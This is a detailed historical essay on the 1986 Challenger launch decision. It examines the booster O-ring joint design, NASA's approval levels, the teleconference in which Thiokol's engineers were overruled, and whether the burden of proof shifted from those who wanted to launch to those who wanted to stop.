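# The Challenger launch decision and the burden of proof for stopping

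## The shuttle, its booster joints and the rule for approving a launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after its launch at 11:38 a.m., and all seven people on board died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the forecast cold. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters might fail but could not prove that they would, and their managers overruled them. The launch decision has since become a standard case, in rocketry and well beyond it, for the question of who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Either the people who want to go ahead must show that it is safe enough, or the people who want to stop must show that it is not.

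President Reagan appointed a commission, chaired by former Secretary of State William P. Rogers, to find the cause of the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, remains the main record of the decision and reprints long stretches of testimony. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, is more sympathetic to Marshall, which managed the boosters. It faults the commission for dismissing the testimony of Marshall's engineers and managers, who said they had studied the booster joints carefully and judged them safe. The two accounts disagree about what people believed and how much to blame them, but they mostly agree on how the joint worked.

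### Burden, standard and default

The burden of proof is the duty to make the case, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The default is the outcome if the burden is not met. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the default is that the defendant goes free. Jurors who think the defendant is only probably guilty must therefore acquit, and their verdict does not establish innocence. The burden and the standard can vary separately. In a civil case, the party bringing the claim usually bears the burden but must show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

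If a launch rule puts the burden of proof on proceeding, the default is to stay on the ground unless someone shows that the rocket is safe enough to fly. If the rule puts the burden on stopping, the default is to launch unless someone shows that the rocket is unsafe. Under either rule, somebody still has to decide how much evidence is sufficient. "Safe enough" cannot mean free of risk, since the Rogers Commission itself accepted that nobody can eliminate the risk of space flight.

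Lawyers divide the burden of proof further, into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade. In England and most American states, a defendant who claims self-defence has only the first duty. He must point to some evidence, such as an injury or a witness, and the prosecution must then disprove his claim beyond reasonable doubt.

It is reasonable to expect an engineer who wants to halt a launch to bring evidence, such as a test result, a damaged part, or a forecast of colder weather than at any earlier launch. That does not mean the engineer must convince the others that the rocket will fail. People in a meeting can easily confuse these two duties, because "show us your data" can be a request for a reason to investigate or a demand for proof.

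### How a booster joint sealed

The shuttle consisted mainly of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank of liquid propellant, and two solid rocket boosters. Thiokol made the booster motors in Utah and sent them to Florida by rail, so each motor had to travel in segments. Workers at the launch site stacked four segments to form each motor, which left three "field joints" in each booster. At each joint, a tongue (the tang) on the rim of the upper segment fitted into a groove (the clevis) on the rim of the lower one.

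Two O-rings, rubber rings just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint and closed the gap between the tang and the inner wall of the clevis. Putty on the inward side was meant to keep the burning gas off the rubber. Thiokol had based the design on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had a single O-ring in each joint, and added a second as a backup. The officials who chose Thiokol in 1973 praised this arrangement because a port between the two rings allowed a simple leak check. But the second ring required a longer tang, which the Rogers Commission noted bent more easily under pressure.

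The O-rings relied on pressure from the motor to push them into position. At ignition the gas was supposed to press the putty outward, the putty would compress the air in front of it, and the air would drive the first, or primary, O-ring across its groove and into the gap. If the primary ring failed to seal, the secondary was meant to seal the same way. The leak check made it slightly harder for the primary ring to seal, since it pushed that ring to the wrong side of its groove and left it farther to travel.

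The pressure that seated the ring also opened the gap. Thiokol had expected the tang and the inner wall of the clevis to press together when the motor fired. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure and found that the two parts bent away from each other. *The Challenger Accident* explains that the joint was thicker and stiffer than the case on either side, so when the case walls bulged outward they levered the joint open, an effect engineers called joint rotation.

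According to the Rogers Commission, the gap in the joint started to widen at ignition, widened fastest after 200 to 300 milliseconds and was fully open by about 600. By then it could have grown by 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 at the secondary. Ideally, the pressure would seat the ring within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds, before the gap had opened much. If the ring seated late, hot gas could get past it (blow-by) and burn away some of the rubber (erosion).

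Joint rotation also made the backup seal less reliable. In January 1979, two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal, and they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable." Thiokol disputed the measurements. In 1980 NASA listed the joint as having a redundant seal, but conceded in the same entry that nobody could verify the redundancy once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Marshall removed the claim of redundancy in December 1982. From then on, NASA's records classed the joint as a point where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Flights continued, and hot gas damaged O-rings on several of them.

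Cold made it harder for the O-rings to seal the joint in time. Assembly squeezed the rings, and as the gap opened a warm ring would spring back towards its round shape and follow the moving metal. Cold rubber recovers more slowly, and the Rogers Commission found that a compressed O-ring was five times more responsive at 75°F than at 30°F. A tight joint also made sealing harder. In the joint that failed, the average gap before ignition was probably about 0.004 inches, small enough to flatten the ring against three walls of its groove and leave the gas no space behind it to push from. Unlike a warm ring, a cold one would have stayed flat as the gap widened.

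At launch the air temperature was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at the next coldest launch, and the commission estimated the coldest part of the failed joint at 28°F, give or take five degrees. Cameras recorded smoke from the lowest field joint of the right booster less than a second after ignition and a flame there at about 58 seconds. The leaking gas weakened or pierced the external tank, and the vehicle broke up. The commission blamed a joint design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the dimensions of the parts, the effects of reusing them, the putty and the loads on the joint. Much of this detail comes from tests that investigators ran after the accident, so it is a poor guide to what anyone could have shown the night before the launch.

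### Who had to approve a launch

NASA divided work on the shuttle among three of its centers. Johnson, in Houston, managed the orbiter. Marshall, in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the main engines, the external tank and the boosters, which made it Thiokol's customer. Kennedy, in Florida, assembled the vehicle and launched it. Launch approval passed up through four levels, starting with the contractors.

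| Level | Who | In January 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors | For the booster motors, Thiokol, whose vice president Joseph Kilminster signed the certificate |
| III | Project managers at the NASA centers | For the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy at Marshall, who reported to Stanley Reinartz |
| II | Shuttle program manager at Johnson | Arnold Aldrich |
| I | NASA's Associate Administrator for Space Flight | Jesse Moore |

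William Lucas directed Marshall, where Mulloy and Reinartz worked, but he was not in the launch decision chain, which ran from Reinartz directly to Aldrich.

The formal route up these levels was the Flight Readiness Review. Each contractor first certified in writing to the NASA project manager at Level III that the parts it was responsible for were ready to fly. At Marshall there was also a presentation to the center director. At Level II, each part of the program confirmed that it had satisfactorily completed manufacture, assembly, test and checkout. The Associate Administrator chaired the final conference about two weeks before launch.

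The written procedure put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. Contractors had to certify readiness with a signature, and silence did not count as certification. Two of the Thiokol engineers most involved in the dispute described ordinary practice the same way. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its position that it was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist on the seals, recalled that engineers in a normal review had to prove there was enough data to launch. Both men spoke after the accident and had reason to stress the contrast with what happened on 27 January, but the written procedure supports them on this point.

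The standard of proof was much less definite. Contractors certified that design and performance were "up to standard," and the commission's account of the procedure gives no figure for acceptable risk. A certificate could so meet the rule without showing much. Kilminster signed Thiokol's certificate on 9 January 1986, the top-level review took place on 15 January, and on 23 January Moore declared the mission ready, subject to some open items. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper these reviews produced. NASA's own investigators concluded, in a team report that the Rogers Commission published as an appendix, that the review had followed established procedures but failed to address critical safety issues with the boosters.

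Once the review was over and the certificates of readiness were in, managers now asked people to report problems, and the countdown went on unless somebody did. A Mission Management Team took responsibility for the shuttle 48 hours before launch and met a day ahead to close open items and hear of new problems. When high winds forced a postponement on 27 January, the team polled the participants on launching the next day and asked them to name any constraints. That afternoon, with temperatures in the low twenties forecast, it decided to continue the countdown and asked its members to call if a problem came up. It seems fair to read this as a duty to produce evidence, since whoever saw a new problem had to raise it. The procedure, as the commission describes it, did not require that person to prove that the problem would destroy the vehicle. A certificate of readiness was reliable only for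 the conditions that its signatories had in mind.

The other safeguard was the Launch Commit Criteria, a set of limits for launch day. NASA still uses such limits. KEDT (2026), a Texas public broadcaster, reported in January that Artemis II, a crewed mission to the Moon, could not launch if the temperature at heights of 132.5 and 257.5 feet stayed above 94.5°F for 30 consecutive minutes. With a limit like this, nobody has to argue on launch day about whether the heat is dangerous, because the people who wrote the rule already decided that. Some shuttle criteria were less strict. If the weather was bad in the area where ships recovered the spent boosters, for example, managers only had to discuss it.

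Shuttle launches had a general temperature range of 31 to 99°F but no separate limit for the booster joints. Mulloy objected on 27 January that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch. The next morning, a team inspecting the pad for ice used an infrared thermometer and measured about 8°F near the lower end of the right booster. Charles Stevenson, who led the team, told the Rogers Commission that they had not reported the booster temperatures because the launch criteria contained no limit to compare them with. Gene Thomas, the launch director, learned of Thiokol's objection only after the accident. He testified that he would have expected the criteria to include the 53°F limit that Thiokol's engineers had asked for, and that he would not have launched below it.

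## The teleconference of 27 January 1986, step by step

The objection that Thomas learned of only after the accident began with a question from NASA. At about 1 p.m. on 27 January, soon after high winds had forced the postponement, Mulloy's manager for the booster motors at Marshall, Larry Wear, asked Thiokol manager Boyd Brinton whether the company had any concerns about the cold weather forecast for the next morning. Wear also asked what Thiokol had said about cold after flight 51-C in January 1985, the coldest launch so far. Brinton telephoned the plant in Utah, and the engineers there began looking into it.

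As far as Mulloy knew, nobody recorded the calls that followed. The evidence consists of the charts, one telefax, some notes and what the participants remembered weeks later. The Rogers Commission included a chronology in its report and published the hearings separately under its full name, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986). The witnesses largely agree on the order of events but disagree about some of the words used and, more often, about what the speakers meant. All times here are Eastern, two hours ahead of Utah.

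### The afternoon and the first call

At 2 p.m. Mulloy told the Mission Management Team that he saw nothing in the boosters to prevent a launch the next day. His staff had checked the temperatures of some batteries and fuel modules, which had their own launch limits. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) on 26 February that nobody at the meeting had mentioned O-rings.

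Half an hour later Robert Ebeling, who managed ignition systems and final assembly for the motors at Thiokol, called Boisjoly and several other engineers to an hour-long meeting in Utah. Ebeling recalled that the engineers were adamant, because the forecast temperature was far below those of earlier flights and also below those for which they had qualified the motor.

At about 4 p.m. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project for Thiokol and was in Florida for the launch. The engineers had heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F. McDonald got a forecast from the launch center and passed it on. It gave a low of 22°F at around 6 a.m. and about 26°F at 9:38, the planned launch time. He told Ebeling to bring in Lund, the vice president for engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a launch temperature, with reasons. He said the decision should be made by engineering,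 not program management. He then called Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, who arranged a teleconference.

The first call, at 5:45 p.m., linked Utah, Huntsville and Kennedy, but McDonald and Mulloy both missed it. Thiokol had no charts to send yet. Its people explained their concerns about the seals and, according to the commission's chronology, said they thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy at Marshall, took this as advice to delay, but Reinartz took it as a set of questions for the right people to examine. The group agreed to hold a larger call at 8:15, when everyone would have the data.

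Lovingood proposed that Lucas, Marshall's director, and James Kingsbury, its head of science and engineering, join the later call. At about 6:30 p.m. he telephoned Reinartz and told him that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and that Reinartz should alert Aldrich at Level II. Reinartz did not alert Aldrich. At about 7 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy went to Lucas's motel room and told Lucas and Kingsbury about Thiokol's concern and the coming call, but Reinartz could not recall passing on Lovingood's proposal that they take part. Lucas testified that he asked the two men to let him know what happened. When questioned by a commissioner, Reinartz confirmed that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

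### The main call, 8:45 to 10:30 p.m.

The main call started half an hour late because Thiokol's charts were still coming through the fax machines. The commission listed 34 participants, 18 from Thiokol and 16 from NASA. Fourteen were in Utah, 15 in Huntsville and five at Kennedy, where Mulloy, Reinartz and McDonald sat in the same room. The most senior participant in Utah was Jerald Mason, who ran all of Thiokol's operations there. The most senior in Huntsville was George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, who had managed the booster project from 1974 to 1982. Nobody from Level I or Level II took part.

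The engineers had put the charts together that afternoon and evening, some by hand, and presented their own work. Lund's conclusions and recommendations had not arrived when the call began, so Marshall's people first discussed the data without having seen what Thiokol recommended.

Boisjoly reused a chart from a briefing at NASA headquarters the previous August. It showed that the secondary O-ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. On a second chart, he argued that cold would slow the primary ring and could delay its sealing past that point, when the secondary might no longer work as a backup. He compared pressing a cold O-ring into the gap to shoving a brick into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge. His main evidence was flight 51-C, whose O-rings had been at 53°F by Thiokol's calculation. He had inspected those boosters after the flight and found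 jet-black grease between the two rings, over an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 in another, where hot gas had got past the primary.

Someone then asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He answered that he could not, but he knew colder was "away from goodness." Another participant, whom he could not later identify, pointed out that flight 61-A had also had blow-by the previous October, with its O-rings at about 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on 51-C had been much worse. When someone asked again for data, he said he had only what was on the charts. He and Arnold Thompson, who supervised the work on the motor cases, had been trying since October to get better measurements of how fast a squeezed O-ring springs back. Mason confirmed that the comparison of 51-C and 61-A became the main point of dispute.

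Lund presented last. His chart contained a recommendation to launch only if the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and to use the forecast to choose a suitable launch time. The limit applied to the temperature of the rubber, which Thiokol had to calculate, rather than the air temperature. Thompson estimated that the O-rings would be at 29°F for the planned launch. Lund told the commission that the engineers had seen some gas get past the seal at 53°F and did not know how much lower they could go.

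Boisjoly was pleased with this recommendation and believed it was unanimous. Mason remembered it as more provisional. He said the charts had to go out before the group in Utah had finished talking, and that 53°F was "the only opinion that survived everyone."

Marshall's managers then responded. Mulloy first asked Kilminster for his recommendation, because Mulloy took recommendations from Thiokol's program office, not its engineers. Kilminster said that, given the engineering advice, he could not recommend launch. Mulloy then said that NASA had already stopped counting on both seals. He argued that even if the cold disabled the primary ring, the secondary was already in position and would seal before the joint opened. He concluded that Thiokol's data did not change the basis on which the shuttle had been flying.

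Reinartz asked Hardy for his opinion. Boisjoly, McDonald, Lund and Mason all remembered Hardy saying he was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation. Hardy remembered the phrase as "somewhat appalled," and said he had been referring to some of the data and Thiokol's interpretation of them. He supported Mulloy's assessment, but nobody disputes that he also said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Reinartz testified that if Thiokol had held to its advice, Marshall would have gone to Johnson and explained why it did not recommend a launch.

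Reinartz also questioned the 53°F figure. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor for 40 to 90°F and asked McDonald whether that was right. McDonald said he thought so, but that the engineers had based their advice on flight experience, and the forecast was well below that.

Mulloy objected to a last-minute launch criterion in the best-known remark of the evening, widely quoted as "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He did not deny using some of those words, but he said the quotation left out their context. By his account, NASA had flown 24 times with no limit on joint temperature, a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April, and he wanted everyone to consider that carefully before drawing conclusions.

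He could not remember whether he had said this during Thiokol's later break or after it. The only people who had told him they heard it were at Kennedy, so he believed it had not gone out over the line. McDonald placed the complaint about launch criteria earlier, during the presentations, and thought it had influenced the decision. Mason, who was in Utah, did not dispute the April remark when the commission's staff put it to him. He said that neither it nor Hardy's comment had much affected his own thinking, although the engineers had probably reacted to them more than the managers had.

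At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Witnesses disagree about how far this was Thiokol's own idea. McDonald had told the commission in a closed session on 10 February that NASA did not consider the recommendation acceptable and had "directed" Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy flatly denied this. Mason also rejected the word "directed" and said NASA had explained its own reasoning and asked whether Thiokol felt strongly that 53°F was the lowest rational temperature. Lund recalled that Marshall had rejected Thiokol's rationale and asked the company to consider some other points, and that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. Despite these differences, all of the witnesses described NASA, Thiokol's customer, arguing against the recommendation, and none described an order to change it.

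Just before Thiokol left the line, McDonald spoke up, for the first time that evening by Mulloy's account. He asked his colleagues to remember that the secondary O-ring was in a better position to seal than the primary. Mulloy and Hardy thought he was endorsing a point Hardy had made, and Hardy took the remark as support for launching. McDonald testified that he had said the cold was bad for both rings but worse for the primary, and that he had wanted the engineers to consider this difference when they chose the lowest acceptable temperature. His remark helped build the argument for launching, even though he was the most persistent opponent of the launch at Kennedy. Mason said the group had been so focused on the primary ring that they now took a fresh look at the secondary.

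### The caucus in Utah

The caucus, planned for five minutes, lasted about thirty. About ten engineers stayed in the room with four managers: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who headed the space division. Boisjoly remembered that Mason opened by saying a management decision was necessary.

According to Mason, the group went back over the technical arguments and found a new one. The worst erosion on any flight had removed 0.038 inches of rubber. In tests, engineers had deliberately cut pieces out of O-rings, and the rings still sealed with about 0.125 inches gone. If the cold slowed the primary ring, hot gas might burn away more of it, but the damage could be three times the previous worst before the ring failed. If the primary failed anyway, the secondary ring was behind it. Mason said that the cutting tests had not come across clearly in the earlier discussion.

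Boisjoly and Thompson kept objecting. By Boisjoly's account, Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table, put a pad of paper in front of them and sketched the joint again. He stopped when he realized that he was not getting through. Boisjoly then turned to photographs of the soot on 51-C and 61-A and argued that it was plainly worse on the colder flight, but he also gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. A commissioner later asked him what had motivated the people on the other side, and he answered that they thought he had not conclusively shown a connection between temperature and blow-by.

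Mason decided that the people in the room would not reach a unanimous position. He said that the remaining question was a matter of judgment, which was management's responsibility. He turned to the other three managers and, in the words that Boisjoly reported, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Among the four, Lund represented the engineers. He had presented the 53°F recommendation an hour or so earlier, and his department was separate from the program office so that it could act as a check on it. Lund now agreed with the others that it was reasonable to launch at a lower temperature. He later said that the group had ended up looking for proof that the motor would fail, and had found none.

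Boisjoly said nobody polled him or asked for his help with the final chart. Lund and Mason remembered the managers' review as a calm and rational discussion of the facts.

Mason took no vote, so it is hard to say how the engineers divided. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that five or six of them would probably have called the lower temperature less conservative and said they did not know whether the joint would work. Lund guessed that about as many thought the launch acceptable, but called this "a very estimated number." Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching before or during the caucus, though he knew some had since said they would support the decision. Thompson believed that none of the 24 or 25 people working for him would have disagreed with him. Mason called that conjecture, since not all of them had known there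 was an issue.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked for the names of the company's four best seal experts. Lund named Boisjoly and Thompson first, and both had opposed the launch. The third, Jack Kapp, had told Lund after the meeting that he would have made the same decision as the managers. Lund did not know the view of the fourth, Jerry Burn. Lund's estimate of an even split is weak evidence, since he was guessing the views of people who had mostly kept quiet. But Kapp's statement makes it doubtful that the engineers all objected.

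While Utah was off the line, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He doubted that Thiokol had qualified every part of the motor down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine," because that much propellant would hardly cool even if the motor stood for hours in air at 100 below zero. He could see why NASA might question the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F. In Huntsville, Hardy went over the data with his advisers in small groups and found that none of them disagreed with his interpretation. The engineers in Utah heard none of this because all three sites were on mute.

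### The telefax

Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and read out Thiokol's reasons for recommending launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone had a different position or further comments, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and the call ended at about 11:15. Kilminster signed a one-page telefax, which reached Kennedy about half an hour later. Mulloy read it aloud to the commission on 14 February.

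| Statement in the telefax | How it bore on the launch |
|---|---|
| Challenger's O-rings will be 20°F colder than those on flight 51-C. | Against. Kilminster later said that the figure should have been 25. |
| The temperature data are "not conclusive" for predicting blow-by past the primary O-ring. | On its own, neither for nor against. |
| Colder O-rings will be harder, and harder O-rings will take longer to seat. | Against. |
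| More gas may pass the primary O-ring before it seats. | Against. |
| An O-ring can tolerate three times the erosion seen on 51-C and still seal. | For. |
| If the primary O-ring does not seat, the secondary will. | For. |
| Pressure will reach the secondary before the metal parts rotate, and the leak check has already put that ring where it needs to be. | For. |
| Thiokol recommends that the launch proceed on 28 January. | The recommendation. |
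| Challenger's motors will not differ significantly from those of 51-C. | For. |

Much of the first half of the telefax is the engineers' own case. Thiokol still claimed that cold would harden the O-rings and slow them down, but it drew a different conclusion from not knowing how much. On Lund's charts, that uncertainty was the reason to stay at 53°F. In the telefax, the managers called the temperature data inconclusive and then listed reasons why the joint could tolerate a slower seal. McDonald recalled hearing over the line that Thiokol had found the influence of temperature to be inconclusive, "and therefore they recommended a launch." Rogers asked him what "inconclusive" meant, and whether Thiokol had found new data overnight. McDonald could not tell him, because he had not been in the room in Utah. Mason's answer was that the decision had become "a matter of judgment rather than a matter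 of data."

The comparison with 51-C changed in a similar way. Lund told the commission that, before the caucus, his engineers had concluded that they had no data to indicate that Challenger's motors were different from those of 51-C. On his charts, that finding came just before the advice to wait for 53°F. In the telefax, the lack of evidence for a difference became a prediction that there would be no significant difference. 51-C was also an odd flight to choose for reassurance because, although it had returned safely, it had suffered the worst blow-by of any flight.

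The claim about the secondary O-ring was stated with the fewest qualifications and was the most open to challenge. Thompson testified that the joint had no working secondary after the first 100 to 125 milliseconds, so that ring could seal only if the gas reached it within that time. Joseph Sutter, another commissioner, complained after two hours of testimony that he still could not tell whether anyone had considered the secondary seal effective.

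The telefax gave no minimum temperature to replace the 53°F limit. Mason had said the question was how far below 53°F Thiokol could go, but the managers answered it for only one launch. Kilminster also did not mention in the telefax that any engineer disagreed. Rogers asked Mason whether anyone at Thiokol had told NASA about the disagreement. Mason said no, though he thought the long discussion had made it clear that the company was not unanimous. Hardy testified that he had known of Boisjoly's strong concern but not how widely others shared it.

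### After the call

Boisjoly listened in Utah while Kilminster read the recommendation. He disagreed with some of the statements but did not say so during the call. He told the commission that he had already had his say, that managers had the right to take an engineer's advice and then decide, and that he left the room "feeling badly defeated."

McDonald was still objecting, but only to the people in the room with him at Kennedy. He had told Mulloy that he would not sign the recommendation and that it would have to come from the plant. McDonald considered this unusual, since it was normally his job to say whether Thiokol was ready for a flight. Mulloy said he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that Kilminster signed all the readiness documents. Kilminster's signature on the certificate of 9 January fits Mulloy's account of who normally signed, but it does not show whether anyone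 asked McDonald to sign on the 27th.

McDonald then asked them to reconsider once more, and whether they could launch in the late afternoon, when the forecast was 48 to 50°F. He was told that NASA had considered this, but that visibility would be poor at one of the emergency landing sites across the Atlantic. He answered that three reasons together ought to be enough to rule out a morning launch: the O-rings; the booster recovery ships, which were fighting 30-foot seas and heading slowly for shore; and the ice forming on the launch pad. If anything went wrong, he said, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions for which Thiokol had qualified the motor. The NASA managers replied that these were not his concerns, but that they would pass them on in an advisory capacity.

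At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. Mulloy told him that the ships would be out of position and that NASA would probably lose the boosters' parachutes and some other hardware, worth around a million dollars by McDonald's recollection. They also briefly discussed the ice. Aldrich decided to proceed. McDonald came in with the telefax during the call and wrongly assumed that they had dealt with the O-rings while he was waiting at the machine. Mulloy confirmed to the commission that he had left out the discussion with Thiokol, and Aldrich confirmed that he had heard nothing about a threat to the flight itself.

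The written launch criteria, which covered weather in the recovery area but not joint temperature, help to explain why Aldrich heard about the parachutes and not about the seals. Mulloy and Reinartz both testified that the O-ring question belonged to Level III, that it violated no launch criterion and required no waiver, and that they had resolved it. Under this practice, Aldrich would have heard about the dispute had Thiokol not given way. General Donald Kutyna, a commissioner, found this hard to accept. He said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing was going to fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

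Lucas heard the outcome from Mulloy and Reinartz at about 5 a.m. in the launch control center. He testified that he knew some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. But Reinartz had told him that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed, and Lucas had seen Kilminster's telefax. He said he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. He did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was outside the reporting channel.

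The Mission Management Team met again at 9 a.m. and discussed the ice. Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer, had raised its own concern about it. Nobody appears to have mentioned the O-rings. Aldrich testified that he, Moore, Lucas and Reinartz spent much of the five or six hours before the launch in the same area of the control center, and that 20 minutes and again nine minutes before liftoff, he and Moore asked each project whether it was ready. The booster joints did not come up. Moore, Aldrich, Thomas and the director of Kennedy all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Another commissioner asked Aldrich whether he would have gone ahead if he had known. Aldrich said he would have reviewed the question in detail at his own level but could not say what the decision would have been.

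## Whether the burden of proof really moved that night

Several Thiokol men described pressure from a change in what they had to prove. No witness described an order to reverse the company's recommendation. On 25 February 1986 Rogers asked Lund why he had seemed to change his mind when he changed his hat. Lund answered that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready, but said of that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Rogers asked whether he had honestly believed he had a duty to prove the motor would not work. Lund said that was "kind of the mode we got ourselves into," and that it took him several days to notice that the roles had switched.

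If Lund was right, the burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to stop, and thin evidence that would normally have kept the shuttle on the ground allowed it to fly. The people on the call disagreed about whether this happened, as did the official inquiries and later historians.

### The engineers' account

The best-known version of the claim comes from Boisjoly's testimony, in which he repeated a colleague's summary that the aim of the meeting was to launch and that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was not safe. When commissioner Arthur Walker asked where the pressure on Thiokol's managers had come from, Boisjoly pointed to NASA's comments on the call, but said that he could not speak for the managers and was describing what he had felt. McDonald gave the commission similar testimony, which *The Challenger Accident*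 quotes. He said a contractor normally had to prove that its hardware was ready, but this time "we had to prove it wasn't," and he had felt that as pressure.

Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, gave Congress a similar explanation on 17 June 1986. He said that the engineers "could not prove that it was unsafe" to fly below 53°F, so the managers reviewed the data again and judged the launch safe. Locke had not been on the call, but he was speaking for the company, and he seemed to see nothing odd in citing the lack of proof as part of its reasoning. He also said that Thiokol would surely have decided otherwise had it known how cold the failed joint was, perhaps 16°F by the company's own estimate. That temperature would not have proved that the joint would fail either, so if Locke was right about what his managers would have done, they were not really requiring proof of failure.

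Feynman told Boisjoly at the hearing that nobody could have supplied such proof. Challenger had six field joints and only one failed, so an engineer who had "proved" that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about the other five. Boisjoly agreed and said he had worried that cold would change the timing of the seal and put the joint "in another regime."

These accounts are consistent but not independent. The witnesses worked for one company and had four weeks to talk before the February hearings, and all had reason to say that the customer had pushed them. Lund's account is the most persuasive because it also embarrassed him. He was the vice president who gave way, and he told the commission that he should have seen what was happening.

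### Marshall's account

Mulloy began his account of the evening by telling the Rogers Commission that some of what had been said about it was at best misleading. Hardy acknowledged that people had asked "penetrating questions," but he thought the discussion was much like those on many earlier flight readiness issues. He said anyone who wanted to speak could. Reinartz called the discussion "deliberate and intense" but not very heated. Frank Adams, Mulloy's deputy, said he had sat through the same sort of questioning thousands of times. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Mulloy believed that Marshall had kept to the usual roles of government and contractor and had never asked Thiokol to prove that an O-ring would fail.

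Marshall's managers could also point out that Thiokol did not need to prove anything to stop the launch. Hardy had said on the call that he would not go against the contractor, and Boisjoly, who had no reason to help him, confirmed it. Lucas told the commission that he could not recall Marshall ever knowingly overriding a contractor's decision on whether to launch. If these statements were sincere, Kilminster could have returned from the caucus and repeated his first answer without any new data. That would have taken some nerve, since Hardy had called the recommendation appalling in the same exchange, but Thiokol would still have had a veto.

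Two people on Marshall's side found the evening strange. William Riehl, a materials engineer in Huntsville, wrote in his notes, "did you ever expect to see MSFC want to fly when MTI-Wasatch didn't?" (MSFC is Marshall and MTI-Wasatch is Thiokol's plant in Utah.) At Kennedy, Cecil Houston told his Thiokol counterpart that Marshall was usually more conservative than the contractor and that the roles were now reversed. Riehl's note is valuable because he wrote it before the accident. However, both men were remarking on which side was more cautious. Marshall could have been less cautious than Thiokol and still have expected Thiokol to show that the motor was ready.

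The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the dispute in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She began by looking for misconduct, which by her definition required breaking rules, and closely studied three of the most controversial apparent violations. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a page about the book by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her on how she came to doubt that they were violations. Her explanation of the decision is that people at NASA and Thiokol mostly followed their organizations' working rules, including one to challenge any engineering claim hard.

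Vaughan's interviews give this reading some support from Thiokol's side. Brian Russell, an engineer who took part in the caucus, told her that the call had been "very much like a Flight Readiness Review," because they were discussing whether the vehicle was ready to fly in the expected conditions. *The Challenger Accident* also describes the call as an impromptu flight readiness review. The comparison supports Marshall on the meeting's tone but not on its outcome. In a real review, those who wanted to launch had to show that the shuttle was ready, so the admission on a chart that nobody knew how the seals would behave at 29°F should have been enough to stop the launch.

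Both sides may have described the evening accurately. At an ordinary review, Thiokol claimed that the motor was ready, Marshall attacked the claim, and any gap in the data counted against launching. On 27 January, Thiokol claimed that it was not safe to launch below 53°F. Marshall attacked this claim in the same way, but now any gap in the data counted in favor of launching. Adams could hear the questions he had always heard, while Lund had to prove the opposite of what he usually proved. The burden could have shifted without anyone at Marshall deciding to shift it or even noticing. Boisjoly later said that Marshall's engineers, following Lucas, would decide only on a "complete, fully documented, verifiable set of data." Requiring such complete data makes an organization more cautious when someone is asking to launch, but less cautious when someone is asking to wait.

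Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), with Boisjoly as a co-author, acknowledge in a footnote that the participants dispute whether the burden shifted. But they understood that Thiokol had certified the boosters only down to 40°F, and the boosters would be firing below that temperature. They therefore find it hard to see how NASA could have thought Challenger ready unless it presumed that a flight would succeed if nobody could show that it would fail.

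That conclusion is too strong, because Marshall's managers were not arguing only from the absence of proof. They also had evidence for launching, though some of it was weak. Mulloy believed that the secondary ring would seal, and he cited two tests in which a full-size O-ring had worked at 30°F under pressure that rose as fast as a motor's. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked whether the tests had used an actual joint, Mulloy said that they had used a scaled test device. He also said that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant.

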